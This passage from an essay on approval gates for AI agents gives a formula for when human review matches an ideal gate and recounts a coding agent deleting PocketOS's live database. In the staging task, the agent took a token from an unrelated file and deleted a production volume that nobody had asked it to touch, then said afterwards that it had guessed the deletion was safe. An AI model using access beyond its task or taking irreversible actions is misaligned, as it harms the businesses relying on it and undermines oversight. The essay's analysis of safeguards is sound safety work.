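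In general, if an action has a chance p of doing harm h, a successful repair leaves r, and an ideal gate would lose g on average, the required certainty is

q = (ph − g) / (p(h − r))

If the gate would do better than review when no repair is possible, review can match it only if a large enough share of repairs succeed. That share, q, rises with the stakes. For example, a deletion might have a 1% chance of creating 1,000 hours of work, which a successful repair would reduce to 20 hours, while blocking a harmless deletion would create 1 hour. The ideal gate blocks the deletion, which creates 0.99 hours of work on average, and review matches that when q is about 92%.

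A classifier that treats every unfamiliar action as irreversible avoids the more harmful mistake of treating an irreversible action as reversible. But the extra approval requests could make people even more likely to approve them without reading.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered.

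The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when its credentials didn't match. It searched for another access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token for managing web domains, but it also gave permission to delete storage volumes at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used it to delete a volume in nine seconds, which appeared to remove the backups too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

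The newest backup that Crane could use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The ordinary backups had only looked unavailable. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* reports a 30-hour outage and recovery two days after the deletion. The remaining harm was therefore the outage and the emergency work, which no backup could reverse.

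A gate could have recognised the problem without knowing the outcome. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, the task concerned staging, and the token came from a file unrelated to the task. The command also contained "volumeDelete". However, the agent sent it as a web request from the shell, so a gate that checked only the tool's name would have missed it.

The command identified the volume only by a code, so it didn't show that the volume held live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons isn't reliable evidence, but a query to Railway about where the volume was in use could have tested that assumption before the deletion.

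There was also good reason for the gate to treat the deletion as irreversible. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same interface. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the loss was permanent and quoted the documentation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." Neither the gate nor PocketOS could have relied on the disaster backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether recovery was possible.

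Under Waghmare and Sufi's classification, the deletion looked like R4 beforehand but turned out to be R3, because recovery needed Railway's staff. If someone had deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard, the company would have waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the user could have cancelled. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the same delay to the interface the agent used. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so with that delay PocketOS could probably have recovered its database the same afternoon.
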